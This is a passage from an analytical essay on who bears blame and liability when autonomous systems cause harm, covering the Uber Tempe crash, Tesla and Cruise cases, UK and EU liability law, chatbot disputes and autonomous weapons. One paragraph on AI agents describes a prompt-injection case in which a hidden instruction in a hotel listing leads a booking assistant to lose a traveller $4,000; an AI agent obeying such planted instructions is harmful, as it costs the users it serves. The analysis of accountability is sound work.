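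Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. Its system was also designed to protect pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was going. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

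Uber had technical reasons for switching Volvo's system off. Its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands from the two systems. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. It also tested a later version of its own software in a simulation of the crash. That version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

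Matthias's argument applies to only part of this case. Nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then as something unknown, then as a bicycle. But everyone who works on unfinished software expects it to misclassify things, and the rule that discarded her previous positions whenever her classification changed was part of the design. An engineer who thought about the rule could have worked out what would happen to a person the software kept reclassifying.

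### The operator's phone

Uber told its operators to watch the road, to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and not to use a phone. A camera in the car filmed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car travelling at 45 mph covers more than 500 metres. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

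Accounts differ on what she was looking at. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Her lawyers said at her sentencing that she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. The streaming records prove that the show was playing but not that she was watching it. If her lawyers were right, Uber may have contributed to her distraction, but she still wasn't watching the road.

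The safety driver could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. Four nights later, a police officer in the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The video the police released makes the road look much darker than it was. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake or steer.

Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, objects that people who supervise a self-driving car perform much worse than people who drive an ordinary one. This is a fair criticism of the estimate. A driver who sees someone in the road knows she has to brake, but a supervisor must first decide whether the car will stop by itself, and Uber expected its operators to step in only if a collision was imminent. Even an attentive operator might have waited too long. This makes it less certain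 that Uber's operator would have saved Herzberg if she had been watching the road, but it does not excuse her for not looking.

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. If her mind had merely wandered, she would have the same partial excuse as an inattentive soldier in a Patriot crew.

But that kind of complacency does not explain why Vasquez streamed a television show. She started the stream at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had not yet grown tired of watching the road that night. The earlier trips may have convinced her that nothing would happen, which makes her choice easier to understand, but she still chose to stream the show, knowing that Uber forbade it. As with the drunk driver, we can trace the harm to what she did earlier.

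### What Uber decided

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She also had no colleague beside her to notice if she neglected her job, and Vasquez probably would not have played a television show if one had been there.

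Uber could have used the camera already filming her in place of the colleague. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because the checks were rare, the real number of offenders was probably higher.

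Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever watched a recording of Vasquez, so nobody knows whether she behaved this way on other nights. If she did, a supervisor watching the recordings could have discovered it within minutes. Uber gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on her professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in the field. Uber's policy was to test operators for drugs, but it never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. A police specialist saw no sign that she was impaired, and the NTSB ruled out drug use by her as a factor. Still, the lack of testing shows that Uber hardly enforced this policy, as was the case with its phone ban.

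### Cause and blame in the NTSB's report

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by having inadequate procedures for assessing risks, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

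The NTSB does not assign blame, though its findings may sound like a verdict with Vasquez at the top. Under a federal regulation, its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and they are not meant to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. A separate law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Both rules fit its job of preventing future crashes.

The facts alone also do not settle which factor was *the* cause. Herzberg would probably have lived if either Vasquez had watched the road or Uber had left Volvo's emergency braking on. To call the first failure the cause and the second a contribution, investigators must judge which matters more, and the NTSB gave no rule for doing so.

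Visual Expert argues that the conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasised how badly people supervise automation. That argument goes too far, because a predictable failure can still cause a crash. But, as in the Patriot cases, a predictable failure also counts against the people who relied on the operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, made a similar point in a separate statement, refusing to call the crash an accident because the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". The managers of the hospital pumps could also foresee harm.

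### A settlement, a letter and a guilty plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, without disclosing the terms. The settlement compensated them but produced no public finding about who was at fault.

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber, so it asked another county to decide on criminal charges. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, wrote in March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in her letter, and the NTSB did not adopt its report until eight months later. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert study of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The rest of the inquiry was therefore likely to concern Vasquez.

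In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She could have gone to prison for up to eight years if a jury had convicted her. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported objections from road safety campaigners, who wanted Uber, the carmaker and the designer of the road to be held responsible as well.

She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber had failed to take precautions and that a crash was bound to happen once it put her in the car alone.

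Negligent homicide, the original charge, requires that someone caused a death through carelessness. Endangerment, in the wording that newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023) quotes, requires that someone *recklessly* put another person at risk, but not that anyone died. Vasquez thus admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind than negligent homicide requires, but no one has been convicted of causing Herzberg's death.

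A guilty plea is also weaker evidence than a verdict after a trial. Vasquez, who is transgender, had said she feared being assaulted in a men's prison. She may have pleaded guilty partly to avoid that risk.

### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb the blame for a machine's failure, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, people blame the nearest operator, although she had little control over how it behaved. This protects the reputation of the technology and, indirectly, of the people who designed and managed it, even if nobody planned it.

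Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, and the instrument they relied on instead misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe in the part of the plant where the trouble started. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, by which they meant the operators' error.

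Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose operators escaped most of the blame. They could not have known it had malfunctioned, and the story became public only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form when an accident becomes news immediately and a visible person could, at least in theory, have prevented it.

The Tempe crash meets both of these conditions. Television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, and the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault but that Vasquez might face charges. Elish, who wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, doubted that anyone should have given a person the job of waiting for a self-driving car to fail.

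But the comparison with Three Mile Island is weak in one important respect, because the operators there were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments. Vasquez was not doing her job, and she needed no instrument to see a woman in the road. She had little control over how the software classified Herzberg, but she could have taken over the car at any time by touching the brake. Elish's definition applies only when people *misattribute* responsibility to the operator, and it is correct to say that Vasquez was responsible.

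The operator was not solely responsible. Tempe fits a narrower version of the idea, in which the operator deserves her blame but also draws attention away from others who deserve some. She may even absorb more of the blame because she is guilty. Many people will accept a television show as the explanation and look no further, whereas if she had been watching the road and reacted too late, people would have asked sooner why the car had not braked.

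The idea also describes the criminal courts better than the NTSB. The courts dealt only with Vasquez, while the NTSB spent much of its report on Uber's failures and did not treat the technology as faultless.

### What each party controlled and knew

Vasquez meets both conditions for blame. She controlled where she looked, and she knew the car might fail, since that was why her job existed. Complacency and Uber's lack of supervision reduce her blame somewhat but do not remove it, because any competent driver knows that a car is dangerous when nobody is watching the road.

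The engineers are harder to judge. They controlled how the software classified objects, what it remembered and when it braked. They should have known about jaywalkers, because Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but its software could not properly anticipate jaywalkers.

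An engineer could reply that test software is unfinished by definition, and that she relied on the operator to correct its mistakes. This is a reasonable defence if she had good reason to expect the operator to be attentive. It is weaker for the engineers who designed the emergency response, because they left the car without hard braking in the situations where the operator had already failed to act. But the NTSB did not say which engineers made these decisions or what managers had told them, so outsiders cannot say how much any one of them is to blame.

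The managers' position is worse because they decided how many people sat in each car, how often anyone checked the video and whether to test without Volvo's emergency braking. They had caught 18 operators using their phones, so they could not reasonably rely on the phone ban alone.

Uber's managers should also have known why attention fails. Elish reports that Google had already changed direction in its self-driving car programme because it did not think it could solve the problem of handing control back to a person in an emergency. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of partly automated cars to find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. CarAdvice's *Uber autonomous car ‘driver’ pleads guilty to fatal crash in the US* cites a WIRED report that several Uber employees had complained about the company's disregard for safety. If those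 complaints reached the managers before the crash, their own staff had warned them too.

Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which Uber's software was driving, 33 happened because another vehicle hit the test car. A manager might cite this as a good record, and it is some evidence that the cars rarely drove into things, but it is little evidence of whether the operators were alert to danger. A long run without serious harm can make both operators and managers complacent.

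Some of the fault belongs to the company as a whole. Engineers restricted the car's braking because they trusted the operator, while managers removed the second operator and rarely checked on the first. Each decision looked more reasonable to someone who did not know about the others. The decisions combined like the five careless checks of the pump's software. Uber had no safety manager, whose job would have been to look at these decisions together.

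As a group agent, Uber could have fixed this before anyone died. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sounded an alert when the operator looked away, kept Volvo's braking system on and changed how its software tracked objects. Improvements after a crash do not prove that a company was negligent before it, because people learn from crashes. But Uber had previously used a second operator and already had a camera in the car, so it did not need the crash to learn that two people watch better than one or that a camera is of little use if nobody looks at the video.

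Arizona had the power to decide whether Uber could test on its roads, but it did not require companies to apply for permission or explain how they would keep operators attentive. California had required permits since 2014, so Arizona's officials had an example to follow. They chose light regulation, and they must have known that test cars make mistakes. Whether this was negligent depends on how much they could reasonably leave to the companies. Their inaction after the crash is harder to defend. The governor suspended Uber's testing, but other companies could still test under the same rules when the NTSB reported in November 2019.

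The city of Tempe had a smaller part in the crash. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told people not to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after Herzberg's death. But nobody had recorded a pedestrian injury on that stretch of road in the previous ten years, so officials had little reason to expect one.

Herzberg could have used the crosswalk about 115 metres away or waited for the car to pass. Its headlights were visible, and Arizona law required her to give way. A blood test found a level of methamphetamine that strongly suggests impairment, and the NTSB thought the drug might explain why she crossed when she did. But she mainly risked her own life, and she could not have known that the approaching car had a distracted supervisor and software that could not predict her path. Her mistake does not excuse Uber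 or Vasquez, since both were supposed to protect people who cross in the wrong place.

### A gap, or blame unevenly enforced?

The Tempe crash did not leave a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because Vasquez was to blame and so, very probably, were some of the managers. We also have less reason to suspect a large responsibility deficit here than in the Patriot cases, because the faults were more serious and closer to the death. Vasquez knowingly broke a rule on the night of the crash, and the managers had removed the second operator only about five months earlier. If the company can also deserve blame, there seems to be enough blame to match the harm.

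Enforcement failed after the crash. The driver, who had the least power over the test programme, received the only criminal conviction. Uber paid a settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and sold its self-driving division in December 2020, but no court decided whether the company or its managers had done wrong. That does not make the driver's conviction unjust. A driver should not escape blame because her employer does, and probation was a fairly mild sentence for someone who had looked away from the road for a third of the trip.

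Prosecutors may also have had good reasons not to charge Uber. They would have had to prove criminal fault, which requires more than the negligence that would justify moral blame, and a company's safety culture is harder to prove to a jury than conduct caught on video. But Polk did not say in her letter whether the problem was the evidence, the law or the absence of wrongdoing. Herzberg's family and the public were entitled to know, for the same reason that White's family were entitled to an explanation of the Patriot shoot-down.

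If we changed the facts of the crash until no one was to blame, Herzberg would probably have survived, so the changed case would not support the view that autonomy creates responsibility gaps either. If Vasquez had been watching the road but reacted too slowly, the managers would still have been at fault for leaving her alone with a car that could not brake properly for a jaywalker. They would have been blameless only if they had provided a second attentive operator, working emergency brakes and software that kept a record of Herzberg's earlier positions.

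## When no human is at the controls: courts and statutes

Investigators could question the Patriot crews and the operator in Tempe. A person at the controls is always a candidate for blame, even if she turns out to have an excuse. Cases with no one at the controls are a better test of the strong claim that autonomy can leave no one to blame, even in principle.

Courts and legislatures have begun to deal with machines that operate without a human at the controls. They usually ask who must pay or fix the machine, and less often who was at fault. A decision is therefore evidence about blame only if it depended on fault.

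### A driver and a carmaker share the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver was present but had left much of the driving to the car, which places the case between Tempe and the driverless cases. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and according to CBT News he was bending down to pick up a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family. Tesla argued in court that McGee alone was at fault.

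The jury disagreed in August 2025. It held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, and it set compensation at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which SAN's *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* explains that Tesla must pay in full. Tesla therefore owes

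0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict does not require him to pay the other $86 million. The victims may never receive any of it beyond what he paid in the settlement.

The percentages only divide up the damages and do not measure blame. They have to add up to 100 percent however serious or trivial the faults were, so a verdict of this kind cannot show a responsibility deficit. For example, a jury could assign 20 percent to each of five engineers whether they had all made small slips or had all been reckless.

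To award punitive damages, the jurors had to conclude that Tesla had behaved badly, so the verdict is some evidence that the company deserved blame, assuming that a company can deserve blame. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) quotes the judge's instructions, which defined gross negligence as conduct so careless that it amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's lives, safety or rights. The jurors were also to consider what Tesla knew about the danger. The $200 million in punitive damages was only about 0.02 percent of Tesla's value, which Hanson Bridgett puts at about a trillion dollars.

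The jurors blamed the driver more than Tesla, but held both responsible. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the result should warn Tesla that blaming the driver may not persuade juries, though it adds that the award might not survive an appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) said Tesla would probably appeal.

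### The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing a street against a red light and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no one at the wheel. It ran over her and stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

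The human driver is plainly to blame for hitting the pedestrian and fleeing. The robotaxi's dragging of her is the better test of the strong claim. If a person had run someone over, stopped, and then driven off with her under the car, we would want to know what he was thinking. The robotaxi had no thoughts of that kind, and nobody was inside it.

The criminal case against Cruise concerned a false report about the crash, not the dragging itself. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the morning after it happened, but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that omitted the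 dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and a later report, ten days after the crash, had the same omission.

Cruise admitted submitting a false record and agreed in November 2024 to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that the company cooperate and adopt a safety compliance programme. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) came closest to addressing the crash itself when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks afterwards, partly because it considered the cars unsafe.

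None of these penalties required anyone to decide who was to blame for the woman's additional injuries. A false report is much easier to prove than a negligent design, since prosecutors need only compare the report with the video. But people can still be blamed for the dragging. Engineers had programmed the car to pull over after a collision. This is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but not when the car has just run over a pedestrian and cannot locate her. Nobody could have predicted this exact sequence of events, but it is well known that a person who is run over can end up under the car. The engineers could easily have written a rule that kept the car still until a human had checked.

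This suggests negligence somewhere in the company, although the engineers may have had reasons that the criminal case never explored. Cruise seems to be another case where the public record doesn't address who was to blame. The false report made that worse, because a regulator can't investigate why a car dragged someone without knowing that it did.

### A traffic stop with nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'," as they posted on social media (reported in Newsday).

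Nobody was hurt, so there was no harm to blame anyone for. The officers had run into a defect in California's traffic law, which was addressed to drivers, and the car didn't have one. A person who makes an illegal U-turn usually gets a ticket whether or not she deserves much blame, and legislators can have the ticket sent to someone else. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that Arizona and Texas had already changed their laws to let police cite robotaxis.

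California chose a milder remedy. Under AB 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, a police officer may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". An earlier draft of the bill would have required police to cite the manufacturer, as LegiScan's *CA AB1777* records. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the manufacturer's representative. The manufacturer must then pass it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car was putting people in danger. A notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute it, according to california.public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*.

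The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, objected that a human driver can be fined for an offence for which a company gets only a notice. The inequality is real, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company with a large fleet. The department has a more serious sanction: it investigates each notice, decides what the manufacturer must fix, and can restrict or revoke its permit if the problem continues, The Washington Times (2026) reported. This approach also suits autonomous cars because those that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake at the same junction, whereas one human driver's illegal turn is little evidence of how others drive.

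The weak point is that the department receives the notice from the company it concerns. After Cruise, a legislature might have preferred that the police send the department a copy directly. However, a manufacturer that misses the deadline risks losing its permit.

California used that power to bar Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one incident, three of them drove into a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo said that nobody was hurt there and that it was working with officials to resume service. The department could act before an injury and without finding anyone at fault, much as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp recommend closing control gaps instead of looking for culprits. But if Waymo had returned its cars to the same zones without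 a fix and one of them had then killed a road worker, its managers could hardly have claimed to be unaware of the danger.

### How Britain names someone to answer

Britain's Parliament tried to settle these questions before driverless cars became common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person sitting in an authorised self-driving car with the system switched on is its "user-in-charge" rather than its driver in the ordinary sense. She must be in a position to take control, but she commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. For example, she is not guilty of dangerous driving if the car runs a red light and hits a cyclist while she is reading a newspaper.

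Her immunity has limits. The car can issue a "transition demand", telling her to take over within a set time. If she is still reading when the time runs out, she becomes liable like any other driver. She also loses immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't, and she commits an offence if she switches the system on when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state. These rules all depend on something she could control and should have known, so they closely follow the conditions for blameworthiness and would make it much harder to turn her into a moral crumple zone.

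Someone else must then answer for the driving. SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains that each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the company that developed it, which must ensure the car keeps meeting the safety requirements. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Anyone who uses a car on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight commits an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone. A person who could not reasonably have known the facts has a defence. Victims can bring civil claims against the car's insurer under a 2018 Act, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. In September 2026, Carrilho wrote on the website Net Zero Compare that the government aimed to have the whole system working in 2027.

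Parliament has deliberately created a gap in criminal liability. If the car hits the cyclist because of an error that nobody could have foreseen, no one has committed a driving offence, although a human who drove that way might go to prison. The insurer pays, and the company has to correct the fault. This is roughly what a defender of the careful developer would recommend. It also shows that legislators can make a named party answerable for every journey without assuming that party will always be guilty.

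### How strict liability works without fault

The European Union goes further on compensation. Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which replaces a directive from 1985, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. Suppose a European hospital buys one of the invented morphine pumps after that date, and the patient whose brain it damaged sues. Her claim would go through these steps:

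1. She picks a defendant. This is normally the manufacturer, but if the manufacturer is outside the EU she can sue the importer or its authorised representative, and sometimes other firms in the supply chain.
2. She shows that she suffered a type of harm the directive covers. Brain damage qualifies.
3. She shows that the pump was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A pump that gives more morphine to a patient whose breathing is failing seems to meet this test.
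4. She shows that the defect caused her injury. If the software is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. It can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.
5. If the manufacturer has no defence, it pays.

The manufacturer would still lose even if it proved that its staff ran every test that competent engineers run. It also cannot easily avoid liability by arguing that the pump learned the behaviour after leaving the factory, because the court must take the product's ability to learn into account. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought that such behaviour undermined the manufacturer's responsibility, but the EU treats it as part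 of the reason the manufacturer owes compensation.

A calculation shows why a legislature might want this even if no one is at fault. Suppose a robotaxi company drives 100 million miles a year and expects to injure two people, at a cost of $3 million each. Strict liability adds

$6 million / 100 million miles = 6 cents per mile

to its costs. If a better sensor would prevent one of the injuries for $2 million a year, the company will buy it, because it saves $3 million. If preventing the other would cost $5 million, the company will pay the victim instead. Suppose a court would agree that spending $5 million to prevent a $3 million injury is more than reasonable care requires. Under a rule of negligence, this second victim would get nothing. Under strict liability she receives $3 million from a company that did nothing wrong, and passengers bear the cost through slightly higher fares.

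That payment is no evidence that anyone deserved blame, because the rule would require it whether the company was careful or careless. Lawmakers can always arrange for someone to pay, because a duty to pay does not depend on what anyone knew or controlled.

Statutes still leave some victims without compensation. A pump can injure a patient without being defective, for instance if it causes far fewer injuries than nurses do and the law does not entitle anyone to expect better. The directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, although member states may limit this defence. The defence is harder to meet than the knowledge condition for avoiding blame, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what a competent engineer would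 know. But where it applies, it excuses the manufacturer in the cases Matthias had in mind, and the patient bears her own loss.

The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped some of the people left out. It applied to fault-based claims and would have required courts, in certain circumstances, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Europe has therefore harmonised its rules on liability without fault, but fault-based claims are still left to national courts.

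California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This seems at first to answer the strong claim directly.

However, AB 316 does not impose strict liability. An injured person who sues for negligence must still prove it, and the defendant may still argue that no one could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that other people share the fault. Matthias's argument depended on the claim that makers cannot predict what a learning machine will do, and a defendant in California can still present evidence of that. The law bars only the weak excuse that the machine acted autonomously. This seems right for a rule about fault, because a defendant who could not have known what the machine would do was not negligent.

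### Chatbots and agents that act through several firms

Air Canada tried a defence close to the one that California later barred. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this once he had travelled, and Air Canada refused to pay him. When he took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found the argument remarkable.

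In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held the airline responsible for the chatbot's information because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Another page of the site stated the policy correctly, but a customer has no reason to trust one page more than another. The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal based it on fault, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Someone at the airline could have tested the chatbot with a question about bereavement fares, an obvious thing for a passenger to ask, so *Moffatt* does not support the strong claim.

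Moffatt dealt with only one company, but when several firms are involved in an AI system's decision, each can say that another one made it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He alleged that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let much of the case proceed on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their legal agent. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated, but under her reasoning Workday cannot escape the case merely because its customers make the final hiring decisions.

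AI agents can make the chain longer. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a hotel. One company sells the assistant, a second built the language model inside it, and a third runs the booking site. A fraudster has hidden an instruction in a hotel's listing, the assistant obeys it, and the traveller loses $4,000. The fraudster is to blame, but he may be impossible to find. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists hidden commands among the known ways an agent can go wrong, so the assistant's seller cannot easily claim that it did not know of the risk. The seller could have required the traveller to confirm the payment. The model's developer could have trained the model to ignore such instructions, and the booking site could have checked its listings.

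In California, AB 316 would prevent the developer and the seller from arguing that the agent acted alone. They could still argue that the booking site was more careless than they were. The EU's directive would not help the traveller, since she has lost only money. Her contract with the seller may limit what she can claim, and she might bear the loss although she did the least to cause it. That would be a gap in compensation, even though several firms were to blame.

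How much a victim recovers also depends on how the law combines the shares. Suppose instead that an agent controlling a home heating system starts a fire, and a court finds $100,000 of damage, for which the seller is 50 percent at fault, the model's developer 20 percent and a third firm, now bankrupt, 30 percent. If each firm owes only its own share, as is generally the rule in Florida, the homeowner receives

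$50,000 + $20,000 = $70,000.

The EU's directive makes firms jointly liable when several are responsible for the same damage. Under joint liability, she can collect the whole $100,000 from the seller, which must then try to recover the others' shares. The seller pays extra without being more to blame, because lawmakers have decided that the other firms, rather than the victim, should bear the risk of one firm's bankruptcy.

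Joint liability gives each firm a reason to find out who else is in the chain before something goes wrong. Firms could then write into their contracts the duties that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* assigns to providers and deployers. For example, the seller could refuse to connect its agent to a booking site that keeps no records. If it connected the agent anyway, a court could trace the loss back to that choice.

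### Why war crimes require intent

The argument over autonomous weapons has been mostly about punishment, where the law is much less flexible. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is generally guilty of a war crime only if they acted with intent and knowledge. It is a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage.

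The laws of war allow an army to attack a military target even when it expects to kill some civilians nearby, as long as it takes precautions and the deaths would not be excessive. Civilian deaths therefore do not prove that anyone committed a crime. One artillery officer may shell a house because a family lives in it, while another shells an ammunition depot and a stray round hits the same house. The family dies in both cases, and the main difference between the war crime and the lawful attack that went wrong is what the officer intended and knew. If a court convicted both officers, it would condemn the second as a war criminal for taking a risk the law allowed.

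Now replace the shell with an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier. The weapon has no criminal intent. The officer who launched it wanted it to attack soldiers. Under the statute, she also counts as intending a result if she was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", so her knowledge of the error rate matters. If the weapon makes this mistake independently in one attack out of 1,000, and she sends it on a patrol with 20 attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is

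1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2 percent.

She was aware only that it might happen, which is not enough. When a minister approves 3,000 attacks, the chance that civilians will die is about 95 percent, so the minister can hardly deny knowing that they will. But the minister has not directed an attack against civilians either, and three expected deaths in 3,000 attacks may not be excessive under the law.

Command responsibility closes less of the responsibility gap than one might expect, because it requires that someone under the commander's control has committed a crime. If a weapon without intentions, rather than a soldier, massacres prisoners, then on a literal reading no one under her command has committed a crime that she could have failed to prevent.

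The resulting gap in criminal liability is wider than any gap in blame. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon has not been tested near villages, but uses it there anyway because she can't be bothered to wait for the tests. She is reckless, and clearly blameworthy if it kills villagers. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but lawyers usually read the Rome Statute as requiring more. She might therefore avoid conviction for a war crime, though her own country could still prosecute her for a lesser offence under military law. Strict liability, by contrast, makes a company pay even when it is blameless.

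A state can also be responsible if its armed forces break the laws of war. It may owe compensation even if no court can convict any individual, though the victims' families might not be able to make it pay.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the treaty's expert group, described the central disagreement in a report carried by ThePrint. Russia, the United States and others say existing law is sufficient. Other states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, because current law places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

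The member states met again in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). As a compromise, states agreed on 21 November that the expert group will write an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that they will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The meeting's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

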